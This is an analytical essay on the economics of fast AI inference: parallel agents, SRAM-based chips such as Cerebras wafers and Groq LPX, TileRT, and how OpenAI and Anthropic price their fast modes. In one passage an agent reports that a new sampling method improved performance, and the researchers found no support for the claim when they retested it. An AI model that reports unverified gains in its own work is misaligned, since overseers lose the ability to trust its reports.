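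Greenblatt also assumes that speed costs nothing extra. A researcher at 50 times human speed needs 10 H100s and one at human speed needs a fifth of an H100, which is exactly in proportion. In the InferenceX example, however, a tenfold increase in speed cut throughput thirtyfold, so the same GPUs could run only a three-hundredth as many agents. TileRT's increase was much cheaper, at 2.2 times the speed for a third less throughput. If research output is proportional to speed × number of agents^exponent, the faster group would produce this much relative to the slower one:

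| Exponent for team size | 10 times the speed, 1/30 of the throughput | 2.2 times the speed, 2/3 of the throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.95 |

Greenblatt uses 0.7 for the smaller step from 800 to 4,000 people. By this rough calculation, a moderate increase in speed is worth having unless large teams work together well, but an extreme increase is worth having only if large teams work together very badly.

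The discussion so far leaves out experiments. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, several readers argue that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. Many ideas that work on small models fail or do harm on large ones. One commenter doubts that researchers could have invented reasoning models through experiments on GPT-2-sized models, which were too weak to learn the skill.

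One reply is that fast researchers could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments near that size. With a thousandth of the training compute, they would lose the equivalent of a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which they might soon make up. Some older discoveries, such as the transformer, have also kept working as models grew.

Another commenter objects to the comparison with SlowCorp. SlowCorp would have 625,000 H100s for each researcher, and nobody today knows how to work that way. A company that had always had so few people would have automated much more of its work. If so, SlowCorp's poor performance is partly due to the sudden change and is weaker evidence of the value of time.

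I find the objection about experiments the strongest. If each round of research takes two hours of thinking and a six-hour experiment, thinking 50 times as fast makes the round only 1.3 times as fast. To speed up research tenfold, the fast researchers would have to learn far more from each experiment or replace most large experiments with small ones.

### How many agents one person can direct

Many jobs also need a person to check each result and set the next task. If the person always has a task ready, then

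agents one person can keep busy = 1 + agent's working time ÷ person's time per task

Suppose an agent works for 30 minutes and its user needs 10 minutes to check the result and give new instructions. The user can keep four agents busy and gets through six tasks an hour. If a faster model cuts the agent's time to 6 minutes, the user can keep only 1.6 agents busy, but still gets through six tasks an hour. Once the user is fully occupied, neither faster agents nor more of them will raise that total. The faster model does leave the user with fewer unfinished tasks to track, and each result arrives sooner.

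In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median agent turn took 38 seconds, and the median wait for the user's next message was 84 seconds. At that pace, one person could keep roughly 1.5 agents busy. Using the average turn of 4.3 minutes instead of the median raises the estimate to about four. Developers weren't working on the task throughout every wait, so they could probably handle somewhat more. For one person to keep ten agents busy, as Sarah Chieng described, each agent would have to work nine times as long as the person spends on it. Parallel agents therefore suit long, independent jobs better than quick exchanges.

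Checking an agent's answer can take far longer than reading it. Virk and colleagues had a team of agents look for faster ways to run speculative decoding. In about 11 hours, the team produced a program 4.58 times as fast as ordinary decoding, while a single agent reached 1.80 times in about 12 hours. The team's program was less accurate than ordinary decoding, at 60.6% versus 65.8%. One agent on the team proposed a new sampling method and reported that it improved performance, but the researchers found no support for this when they collected more data and repeated the test. They warn that users who don't review such work carefully may accept attractive ideas that are wrong.

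Automatic checks can take over some of this work. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes agents that write programs with proofs that a computer can check. A team of agents that split each proof into smaller goals kept benefiting from more model calls, up to about 1,200. A single agent working in sequence did better if it started a fresh attempt after about 22 calls.

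## Chips built for speed and how fully they can be used

When a job can't be divided among agents, faster generation is one of the few ways left to shorten it. Two delays limit that speed on GPUs: reading weights from HBM at every step, and the gaps between thousands of small operations. Several companies make chips that reduce both delays by keeping the model in SRAM. These chips are expensive and hold little data, so an operator needs enough demand for speed to keep them busy.

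### Fast memory and large memory

SRAM is spread across the processor in many small blocks, next to the circuits that use the data, and all the blocks can deliver data at once. HBM sits beside the processor, and its data has to pass through a limited number of connections. But SRAM typically needs six transistors to store one bit, while HBM needs one transistor and one capacitor. Manufacturers can also stack HBM in layers, so it holds far more data in the same space.

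Cerebras gets a useful amount of SRAM by making an enormous chip. Chipmakers normally print dozens of chips on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cut them apart. Cerebras leaves 84 identical sections joined as one processor, the WSE-3, which measures 21.5 centimetres on each side. Defects are inevitable at that size, so the company builds 970,000 cores, uses 900,000 and routes data around the rest.

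SRAM takes up half of the WSE-3 but holds only 44 GB. A single stack of HBM holds 36 GB, and NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GPU has eight stacks. Xie and colleagues estimate that 24 Cerebras CS-3 systems, which have one wafer each, cost as much as five GB300 racks, which have 72 of these GPUs each. By that estimate, one wafer costs about as much as 15 GPUs.

| | One WSE-3 | One Blackwell Ultra GPU | 15 Blackwell Ultra GPUs |
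|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 44 GB | 288 GB | 4,320 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 21,000 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 120 TB/s |
| Operations per second | 15.6 quadrillion (16-bit) | 15 quadrillion (4-bit) | 225 quadrillion (4-bit) |
| Time to read all of memory | 0.002 ms | 36 ms | 36 ms |

For the same money, the wafer has 175 times the bandwidth, while the GPUs have 98 times the memory and can do 14 times as many arithmetic operations per second, though in a less precise number format. Cerebras advertises 125 quadrillion operations per second for the wafer, but that figure assumes the hardware can skip seven of every eight operations.

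The WSE-3 can do only 0.74 operations for each byte it can read. The formula for critical batch size therefore puts its arithmetic limit at less than one user, compared with 295 users for an H100. Reading the weights doesn't limit the wafer's speed even when it serves one person, so sharing those reads among many users saves almost nothing. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for one system cost $450,000, of which the wafer accounts for about $20,000. Much of the rest goes on custom equipment to deliver 25 kilowatts to a single chip and remove the heat.

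### How many wafers a large model needs

A model with one trillion parameters takes up 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter. That fits on two Blackwell Ultra GPUs but needs 12 wafers, which together have 528 GB, leaving only 28 GB for KV caches. If the model has a compact cache of 60 KB per token, a 100,000-token context takes up 6 GB, and the 12 wafers have room for four users with contexts that long.

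Cerebras divides a model's layers among wafers. The first wafer runs the first few layers and sends its results to the second, and so on. With one user, 11 of the 12 wafers are idle at any moment. An operator needs at least 12 requests in progress to keep them all working, and up to that point extra users should hardly slow one another down. But four users' caches fill the spare memory, so the operator has to buy more wafers to fit enough requests to keep the first 12 busy.

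The table shows how much this helps if every user gets 750 tokens per second, the maximum OpenAI advertised for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware, and each system costs $500,000 and runs at full load for four years.

| Wafers | Memory left for caches | Users with 100,000-token contexts | Hardware cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28 GB | 4 | $15.84 |
| 14 | 116 GB | 19 | $3.89 |
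| 24 | 556 GB | 92 | $1.38 |
| 47 | 1,568 GB | 261 | $0.95 |

Nearly four times as many wafers can serve 65 times as many users, because the weights take up the same space however many users share them. The costs exclude power, staff and prefill, and the last row is optimistic, since 261 users would probably slow one another down somewhat. Still, generating tokens very fast could be quite cheap on a large installation that is always full, but at a tenth of full load, the cost in the last row would be $9.50.

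Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) give the price of $500,000 per system in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*. They calculated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, needs about 20 systems at minimum and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. Forty systems cost over $20 million and draw a megawatt. An operator can't start with one machine and add more as demand grows, as it could with a GPU server.

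GPUs can hold far more sessions. After loading the trillion-parameter model, one GB300 rack has room for about 3,400 of the same caches. Five racks cost the same as 24 wafers and have room for almost 17,000 caches, compared with 92 on the wafers. At high speed, though, the GPUs could serve far fewer sessions than they can hold.

However, SRAM only has to hold the caches of requests in progress. Each CS-3 comes with a server that has 6 TB of ordinary memory for other caches. With the model spread over 14 wafers, each wafer stores a fourteenth of every cache and could load its part in about 3 milliseconds. AgentX's median call has 444 output tokens, followed by a 3.84-second pause. At 750 tokens per second, about 7.5 such sessions would fill one slot, and 142 would fill all 19. Their caches would total about 850 GB, and the 14 servers have 84 TB. If enough sessions are open, the wafers can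 therefore keep working while some sessions wait for tools or users.

Long contexts are a bigger problem. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from coding agents, and the median input was 96,300 tokens. Almost half the requests exceeded 128,000 tokens, the longest context Cerebras' public service offered in May. Xie and colleagues expect OpenAI to run GPT-5.6 Sol on wafers with a 256,000-token limit instead of the full million.

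Cerebras can't easily solve this with faster links between wafers. A WSE-3 exchanges only 150 GB per second with the outside, a sixth of what one Blackwell GPU exchanges with its neighbours. The factory prints the same pattern 84 times across the wafer, so to add more connections at the edge, Cerebras would have to add them to every section. The connections in the middle sections would take up space without linking to anything outside the wafer.

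### The CS-4

SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. Cerebras' first three wafers held 18, 40 and 44 GB. The most common version of the next manufacturing process, at 3 nanometres, fits no more SRAM in the same area, so the CS-4, announced in August 2026, still has 44 GB per wafer. Cerebras doubled the CS-4's clock speed, which raises memory bandwidth to 43,000 TB/s.

Xie and colleagues expect the CS-4 to generate tokens nearly twice as fast as the CS-3 at about the same cost per wafer. A rack of three draws 125–135 kilowatts, also nearly twice as much per wafer, so they think performance per watt has improved slightly at best. Cerebras claims up to ten times the CS-3's throughput per watt. A faster clock can't explain a gain that large, so the figure probably also reflects changes to the rest of the system, such as using GPUs for prefill.

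Cerebras's headline claim of generation up to 30 times as fast as on GPUs is also narrow. According to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*, the claim covers one model, gpt-oss-120b, and doesn't name the GPU systems used for comparison.

Cerebras also says the CS-4 can exceed 1,000 tokens per second on models with more than 50 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, a 50-trillion-parameter model would need 569 wafers. Passing results from one wafer to the next takes 2 microseconds, so each token would spend 1.14 milliseconds in transit. That alone would limit speed to about 880 tokens per second. The claim could still be true if speculative decoding produced several tokens per pass or if the weights took up less space.

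### Groq 3 LPX

NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX rack contains 256 small chips. Each chip has 500 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 TB/s, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration*. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has a memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s, but it holds 288 GB and does 25 times as much arithmetic as one Groq chip.

The whole rack has 128 GB of SRAM. A trillion-parameter model would need four racks at 4 bits per parameter, or eight at 8 bits. NVIDIA plans to build its own 4-bit format into the next version of the chip.

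NVIDIA pairs these Groq racks with Vera Rubin racks, whose GPUs hold the KV caches and compute attention while the Groq chips run the rest of each layer. The number of users the system can serve at once then depends mostly on the GPUs' much larger memory. However, data has to travel between the two kinds of chip at every layer for every token.

With few users, the fixed delay in each exchange between chips matters more than bandwidth. Groq's compiler reduces this delay by planning every transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle, so the chips don't have to coordinate before sending data (Peddie, *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference*, 2026).

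Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on LPX with a 100,000-token context and 3,382 with 10,000 tokens, so the longer context caused no slowdown. But the model is small enough to fit on one rack even at 16 bits per parameter, so the test doesn't show how fast a trillion-parameter model would run across several racks and their GPUs.

For models of that size, NVIDIA claims that adding LPX to Vera Rubin gives up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt. According to a daily.dev summary of the company's technical post, the baseline is the older GB200 rack at 400 tokens per second per user. That speed is close to the most a GPU rack can reach, so a large multiple is easy to obtain.

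### A chip that runs one model

Taalas, a startup in Toronto, built a model's weights into the circuits of a chip, so the chip never has to fetch them. According to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026), the HC1 runs Llama 3.1 8B at close to 17,000 tokens per second. That is about ten times the speed of Cerebras' chip, at a twentieth of the build cost and a tenth of the power. These are the maker's figures for a demonstration chip. At the same density, a trillion-parameter model would need 125 chips.

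Such speed often has little practical value. In the earlier example of an agent that writes 500 tokens and then waits eight seconds for a tool, going from 750 to 17,000 tokens per second would shorten the cycle from 8.7 to 8.0 seconds.

The HC1 can use a different context length and accept small add-on weights that adjust the model, but it can't run another model. AMD agreed in August to buy Taalas. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) puts the time from finished model to chip design at two months, which may still be too slow for the leading models. OpenAI extended Ultrafast from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 within about three months, so a chip with Sol built in would have been two models behind. Such a chip might still sell, since many of SemiAnalysis' engineers preferred a fast older Claude model to a slower new one. It would be safer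 to wire in a small model with a task that rarely changes, such as drafting tokens for a larger model.

### Cerebras moves prefill to GPUs

Wafers are poorly suited to prefill, which needs a lot of arithmetic, because GPUs provide much more arithmetic for the same money. In November 2026, Cerebras began using AMD GPUs for prefill on its cloud service and kept the wafers for decode. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, reports that this combination delivers five times the throughput per megawatt of wafers alone, with no loss of speed.

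If the whole gain came from freeing the wafers' time, prefill must previously have taken up at least 80% of that time. The share would have been even higher because the megawatts now include the GPUs' power. The gain therefore partly reflects how wasteful the old arrangement was.

Cerebras ran the test on its own service with one model, GPT-OSS-120B, which is much smaller than the leading models. It compared the new arrangement only with CS-3 systems working alone, so the result doesn't show that wafers plus GPUs produce more per megawatt than GPUs alone. In July, AMD (2026) had also announced up to a fivefold improvement for the trillion-parameter model Kimi 2.6, but that figure came from modelling. Agents might gain less than the users of this service, because most of their input comes from the cache and needs no prefill.

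Amazon (2026) announced a similar service in March, with its own Trainium chips for prefill and Cerebras systems for decode. Cerebras plans to use disaggregation across hundreds of megawatts by the end of 2027. Splitting the work this way makes wafers easier to justify, since operators no longer pay for a wafer's bandwidth while it processes prompts.

### TileRT makes GPUs faster

TileRT targets the same market with GPUs, which it runs more like specialised chips. It compiles the whole decode process into one program, which avoids the delays between thousands of small ones. This also lets some parts of the GPU fetch data while others calculate, and keeps intermediate results in fast on-chip memory instead of writing them to HBM.

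Shan and colleagues measured TileRT generating 340 tokens per second with GLM-5 on eight B200 GPUs, using 8-bit weights and 8,000 tokens of input. That was about three times as fast as the best conventional result with 8-bit weights, 114 tokens per second. The best conventional result overall was 181, using 4-bit weights, which halve the amount of data to read. With 1,000 tokens of input, TileRT reached 494.

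A B200 server's memory bandwidth would allow about 1,500 tokens per second for this model at 8 bits, without speculative decoding. Better software could therefore make GPUs much faster, but it can't raise that limit. SRAM chips keep an advantage at the highest speeds.

Serving one request at a time is expensive. At a hypothetical $3 per GPU-hour, a server that is never idle costs about $20 per million output tokens, not counting prefill. Shan and colleagues calculate that TileRT can be up to twice as fast as conventional software at the same cost per output token. They plan to test it with two, four and eight users, which could lower its cost considerably.

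A machine with one slot is also hard to keep busy without making people wait. Suppose requests arrive at random and take an average of three seconds each, with the usual mix of long and short ones. If the server is busy 80% of the time, the average wait under queueing theory is 12 seconds, which would cancel the benefit of fast generation. With ten servers sharing one queue at the same load, the average wait is only 0.6 seconds. Fast service therefore favours large operators, who can pool enough requests to keep their machines busy without long queues.

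TileRT also takes considerable work to adapt to each new model. In August it publicly supported only GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and GLM-5.1 was already a generation old. Groq's chips and others that rely on compilers have a similar problem.

### The risk of buying the wrong mix

An operator with only GPUs can assign more of them to fast service during working hours and return them to bulk work at night, but an operator with specialized chips has to choose the split when it orders them. Changing the split later takes months of moving and rewiring equipment. Shan and colleagues warn that a wrong guess leaves an operator with either idle fast machines or too few of them to serve its best-paying customers.

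This gives a simple test of whether special chips are worth buying:

break-even utilisation = cost per token on special chips at full load ÷ cost per token on GPUs at the same speed

If a wafer-scale chip at full load generates fast tokens at 60% of what they would cost the operator in hardware and power on GPUs, it has to be busy more than 60% of the time to save money. This threshold assumes that GPUs always have bulk work to do when demand for fast tokens is low. If they don't, chips built for speed can save money at lower utilisation.

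The risk is smaller than it sounds, for two reasons. Above the speeds that GPUs can reach, there is no GPU cost to compare with, so the only question is whether customers will pay enough. Idle wafers can also serve ordinary requests, and although these earn only the standard price, that is better than earning nothing from a machine the operator has already bought.

The split of hardware between prefill and decode can also stop matching the workload. Xie and colleagues note that reasoning models increased the need for decode, and that agents later reduced the need for prefill by reusing their caches. A fixed ratio is unlikely to stay right for the five or more years that these systems last. Cerebras' arrangement can partly adapt, though, because only the wafers have to stay with decode, and the GPUs that handle prefill can also do other work.

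### What the large purchases show

In December 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras, for delivery between 2026 and 2028. At 25 kilowatts per wafer, that is up to 30,000 wafers. Each part of the order runs for three or four years, and OpenAI has the option to buy another 1.25 gigawatts. OpenAI is presumably spending this much because it expects many customers to pay for speed.

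But the terms make the deal a weaker signal than its size suggests. OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion and received warrants to buy 33.4 million shares for almost nothing as the deal proceeds. Using Cerebras' own valuation from the end of 2025, Xie and colleagues estimate that the warrants are worth up to $2.74 billion, or about 10% of the expected revenue from OpenAI. They work like a discount that grows if Cerebras' share price rises. OpenAI could end up with as much as 12% of the company, so it can gain from the deal even if some wafers are underused.

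OpenAI may also have wanted computing power of any kind. Andrew Feldman, Cerebras' chief executive, told analysts in November that long waits for GPUs were creating an opportunity for his company (Wheatley, 2026, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*). A buyer who chooses Cerebras' wafers because they arrive sooner doesn't necessarily value faster token generation.

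Most of the capacity also doesn't exist yet. Cerebras had $26 billion in orders at the end of September, much of it from OpenAI, and adjusted revenue of $230.9 million for the quarter. At that rate, it would take 28 years to fill those orders. Orders had grown by only $1 billion since August, despite recent deals with Amazon and Oracle, which suggests that other customers are starting small. Cerebras apparently signed its agreement with Microsoft after the quarter ended, so the total probably excludes it.

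NVIDIA's deal with Groq is better evidence about the technology than about demand. NVIDIA licensed a rival design even though it had good reason to tell customers that GPUs were enough, and Huang said in NVIDIA's March keynote that the company's own 72-GPU rack "runs out of steam" at 1,000 tokens per second. The deal is weaker evidence about demand because NVIDIA sells chips and doesn't need to keep them in use itself. The licence could also pay off by keeping customers who might otherwise have gone to Cerebras. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New* (2026) describes the licence as non-exclusive, so NVIDIA did not buy sole control of the technology.

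OpenAI later extended Ultrafast to GPT-6 Astra, but ran it on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, at up to about 430 tokens per second. Perhaps it had too few Cerebras wafers, or the model was too large for them, or GPUs were fast enough for most buyers. Whether OpenAI takes up its option on another 1.25 gigawatts will be a better test of the wafers' value, because by then it will know how fully customers use the first 750 megawatts. When Cerebras prepared to go public, its accounts did not assume that OpenAI would take up the option.

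## What customers pay for speed

OpenAI's order for wafers makes sense only if its customers will pay extra for fast output. Price lists are indirect evidence that they will, because a list shows what the seller hopes to charge but not how many customers pay it. A company may also set a price to win customers from a rival or to get more use out of machines it has already bought.

### OpenAI's prices for one model

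The table shows what OpenAI charged per million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Cached input is text that the model processed in an earlier call.

| Service | Input | Cached input | Output | Multiple of standard price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20 | 0.5 |
| Background, within 8 hours | $4.80 | $0.24 | $24 | 0.6 |
| Background, within 2 hours | $5.60 | $0.28 | $28 | 0.7 |
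| Standard | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40 | 1 |
| Fast | $16.00 | $0.80 | $80 | 2 |
| Ultrafast, until 28 February 2027 | $24.00 | $1.20 | $120 | 3 |
| Ultrafast, from 1 March 2027 | $48.00 | $2.40 | $240 | 6 |

Batch and background customers get a discount for letting OpenAI choose when to run their work, so it can use slots that would otherwise be empty. Fast and Ultrafast customers pay a premium for quicker output once the work has started.

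A customer who can wait up to two hours saves $12 per million output tokens, and one who can wait up to eight hours saves only $4 more. Presumably a two-hour delay is enough to move work out of most short peaks in demand. OpenAI is winding down Flex, an older half-price service, so customers who want half price on new models have to use batch.

GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much as Astra at every speed. Its Ultrafast output costs $30 per million tokens, less than Astra's output at standard speed. For similar money, a buyer can choose Astra at standard speed, which is more capable, or Sol in Ultrafast mode, which is much faster. Sol's Ultrafast price will rise to $60 in March.

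Customers who can accept an older level of ability can get faster output for less money. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), the small GPT-5.6 Luna performed about as well as the leading models from a year earlier, at roughly 6% of the cost per task and nearly nine times the speed. Cheap, fast models like this limit what anyone will pay to speed up a large one.

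### The cost of saving an hour

These prices can be converted into a price per hour saved. If GPT-6.2 Astra generates 54 tokens per second at standard speed, as GPT-6 Astra did, a million output tokens take 5.1 hours. At the full advertised speedups of 2.5 times in Fast mode and eight times in Ultrafast, they take 2.1 hours and 0.6 hours respectively.

| Service | Extra cost per million output tokens | Cost per hour saved, output only | Cost per hour saved, typical agent call |
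|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | $40 | $13 | $98 |
| Ultrafast, until 28 February | $80 | $18 | $135 |
| Ultrafast, from 1 March | $200 | $44 | $338 |

The third column applies to a short question with a long answer, where the input costs almost nothing. The last column uses the median GitHub Copilot call, which had about 5,000 new input tokens, 63,000 cached ones and 247 output tokens. At standard speed that call costs 7.5 cents, and output makes up 13% of that. Ultrafast triples the price of all three kinds of token, so the customer pays an extra 15 cents to save four seconds.

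The Copilot count leaves out hidden reasoning. If hidden reasoning doubled the output, the current Ultrafast figure would fall from $135 to $76 per hour saved. An agent's user would still pay several times as much for an hour saved as someone who asks for a long report.

For a company whose programmers cost $100 an hour, Ultrafast would be a bargain for long stretches of reasoning. For short agent calls, it would cost more than the time saved is worth at the $135 rate, even if the programmer did nothing but wait. Developers can choose the service for each request, so an agent could write a long plan in Ultrafast and open files at standard speed, provided that the cached context carries over between services.

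Going from Fast to Ultrafast costs more per hour saved, because Fast mode has already saved most of the time. Counting only output, each additional hour saved costs $28 now and will cost $113 from March.

### How Anthropic's premium fell

Anthropic introduced fast mode in February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* gives the price as $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 at standard speed. After a half-price offer that ran until 16 February, customers paid six times the standard price for up to 2.5 times the speed. With more than 200,000 tokens of context, fast output cost $225 per million tokens.

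Opus 4.7 launched without fast mode and later got it at the same price. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic cut the fast price by two thirds and left the standard price unchanged. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that the standard price of Opus 5.5 is 20% lower than that of Opus 5. The fast price also fell by 20%.

| Model | Standard output | Fast output | Multiple | Extra cost of speed |
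|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | $25 | $150 | 6 | $125 |
| Opus 4.8 and 5 | $25 | $50 | 2 | $25 |
| Opus 5.5 | $20 | $40 | 2 | $20 |

The extra cost of a million fast output tokens fell by 84% between February and September, while the advertised speedup stayed at 2.5 times.

The speed customers received also changed. Xie and colleagues tracked Opus 4.6 using data from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many model providers. Standard output ran at around 40 tokens per second. Fast mode originally delivered more than 100, but by May it had slowed to about 70, which was 1.75 times the standard speed at six times the price.

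### Why the premium fell

Lower costs can explain only part of the fall in the fast price from $150 to $50. If Anthropic had simply become better at running its models, it could have cut the standard price too, but that stayed at $25. The savings would have had to apply mainly to fast service, as they could with better speculative decoding, which helps small batches most. For comparison, OpenAI reported in July that its engineers had used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite low-level software, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. A saving of that size is far too small to account for a two-thirds price cut.

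Competition probably influenced the price of speed. At the end of July, OpenAI replaced its Priority Processing service with Fast mode and sold GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price, the same terms that Anthropic already offered for Opus 4.8. The two companies' standard prices have also converged. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 for input and $40 for output, each 20% less than its predecessor (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). When rivals' prices are this close, charging double for speed may reflect what the other company charges more than what customers would be willing to pay.

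The evidence for weak demand, which would also push the price down, is poor. Xie and colleagues believed in May that fast mode for Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's most profitable product and a big reason for its growth that year. Fast mode's speed fell, possibly because more customers were sharing the machines, though Anthropic might also have enlarged the batches to save money. Anthropic still has a waiting list for fast mode on Opus 5 and rejects fast requests when its servers run out of capacity, which it would have little reason to do if it had too few buyers.

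But demand can be strong at $50 per million tokens and weak at $150. At a third of the price, Anthropic has to sell three times as many fast tokens to earn the same revenue. If each million cost a hypothetical $20 to produce, the profit per million would fall from $130 to $30, and Anthropic would have to sell 4.3 times as many tokens to make the same total profit. The cut therefore suggests that Anthropic expected many more customers at the lower price, unless a rival forced it to cut.

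The current Ultrafast price on the newer models is even harder to interpret because it is temporary. They cost three times the standard price until March, when OpenAI will raise that to six times, the multiple it already charges for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI may have spare capacity to fill, or it may want developers to build products that depend on the speed before the price goes up.

Other AI companies use introductory prices. oaoage's *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）*, a Japanese record of price changes, shows that the standard prices for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon are scheduled to double on 1 December.

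If many customers still use Ultrafast after the March price increase, their use will be much better evidence of demand than use at the current discount. But a newer model may arrive before then, as happened with an earlier offer. *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol* (VeitB, 2026) announced a three-month discount in August that lowered the output price from $30 to $20. By the time the discount ended in November, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Sol for $10.

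### How prices compare with costs

The measured curve from InferenceX gives a rough idea of what speed costs the operator. On that curve, a roughly tenfold increase in per-user speed took 29.5 times as much machine time per token. The relationship between price and speed can be put in the same form:

exponent = log(price multiple) ÷ log(speed multiple)

An exponent of 1 means that doubling the speed doubles the price. With a higher exponent, the price rises faster than the speed.

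| | Price or cost multiple | Speed multiple | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine time on the measured curve | 29.5 | 10.4 | 1.45 |
| Opus 4.6 fast mode, as advertised | 6 | 2.5 | 1.96 |
| Opus 4.6 fast mode, as measured in May | 6 | 1.75 | 3.20 |
| Opus 5.5 fast mode, as advertised | 2 | 2.5 | 0.76 |
| GPT-6 Astra Fast mode, as measured | 2 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra Ultrafast, until 28 February | 3 | 8 | 0.53 |
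| GPT-6.2 Astra Ultrafast, from 1 March | 6 | 8 | 0.86 |

The Ultrafast rows again use the speedup advertised for GPT-6 Astra. Taken at face value, the table suggests that fast mode more than covered its extra cost on Opus 4.6 but doesn't on Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 customers pay twice the price for output that is 2.5 times as fast, which needs 3.8 times the machine time at an exponent of 1.45.

The result depends heavily on whether customers get the advertised speed. Fast mode for GPT-6 Astra also costs twice the standard price, but Vercel recorded only 1.56 times the standard speed. That gives an exponent of 1.57, slightly above the cost curve. The speedup is approximate, and Vercel's data date from soon after the launch, so the true exponent could easily be above or below the curve.

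An average exponent also doesn't show how much steeper the curve gets near the maximum speed. On the example server with a maximum of 278 tokens per second, going from 54 to 135 would raise the machine time per token only 1.6-fold, which a doubled price would more than cover. Going from 100 to 250, also a 2.5-fold increase, would raise it 6.4-fold. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish where their services are on the curve. Ultrafast may have a different curve from standard service, since OpenAI first ran it on different chips.

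Whether Fast mode is more profitable than standard service may depend on whether machines are scarce. Suppose that serving a million output tokens of GPT-6.2 Astra costs OpenAI a third of the $40 standard price, or about $13, for a profit of $27. If Fast mode needs 3.8 times the machine time, the same output costs about $50 to serve and earns a profit of $30 at the $80 price. OpenAI would earn slightly more per token but use nearly four times as much hardware. If it has spare machines, it should sell as much Fast output as it can. When machines are scarce, it would earn far more from standard service, which might explain why sellers limit access to fast modes instead of promoting them to everyone.

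Ultrafast prices seem well above hardware cost. The earlier estimate for TileRT on eight GPUs was about $20 per million output tokens if the server is never idle. At $120 per million, the server would cover its hardware cost if it was busy 17% of the time, or about 8% at $240. The estimate is for GLM-5, which may be much smaller than Astra, and it leaves out prefill and the cost of developing the model. But it suggests OpenAI could afford to leave fast machines idle for much of the day.

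Part of the Fast premium also buys reliability. For GPT-5.6 and earlier models, OpenAI promises enterprise customers 99.9% uptime and a minimum speed, and they may get credits if it misses these targets. The speed target applies to the median request in each five-minute period, so nearly half of the requests could be slower without breaching it. Fast mode for GPT-6 Astra has the same twofold premium but no speed guarantee, so customers who buy it must value the extra speed or steadiness even without one.

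### What buyers have chosen

The most detailed account of a buyer's choice still comes from SemiAnalysis, which spent 80% of its April AI outlay on fast mode for Opus 4.6. Its total AI spending peaked at an annual rate of $10 million. If April was near that peak, the firm was spending about $8 million a year on fast mode, including a $6.7 million premium for speed.

However, fast mode's share of spending overstates its share of the work, because fast tokens cost six times as much as standard ones. If the other 20% of spending went on the same model at standard speed, fast mode produced only 40% of the tokens. If some went on cheaper models, the share was even lower. So even this keen customer probably bought most of its tokens at standard speed.

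Many of the firm's engineers stayed with Opus 4.6 instead of moving to 4.7. According to Xie and colleagues, this was the first time the firm had given up the most capable model for a faster one. The choice is stronger evidence of a preference for speed than the spending is, because the engineers gave up capability they wanted. But the two versions were close in ability, and the engineers apparently weren't paying the bill themselves. They might have chosen differently if the gap had been larger or if they'd had a fixed personal budget.

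The firm kept paying for the service as it slowed from 100 to 70 tokens per second, which raised the price of each hour saved from $30 to $42, counting output only. Xie et al. called it "an increasingly worse deal", but they don't report that their colleagues stopped using it. For a well-paid analyst who is actually waiting, $42 an hour is still cheap. Long contexts would raise that price several times over, as they did for the Copilot call.

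One research firm is weak evidence about the market. SemiAnalysis studies AI hardware, so its staff are unusually interested in speed and quick to try new services. A company that uses models to sort customer emails has different needs, and OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* advises against using Fast mode for large processing jobs.

OpenAI tested Ultrafast with companies in coding, commerce, financial research and customer support. John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street said the speed lets developers work alongside the model in "a more focused and productive way". OpenAI chose both the customers and the comments it published, so the comments show that some businesses like the service but not how many would pay six times the standard price.

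OpenAI has since offered Ultrafast to individuals. Keverenge reports that subscribers to the $200 Pro plan first got access in November, starting with GPT-6.2 Sol, and that those on the $500 plan can use it with either model. Subscribers don't pay per token, so heavy use under these plans would be weaker evidence than heavy use at $120 or $240 per million tokens.

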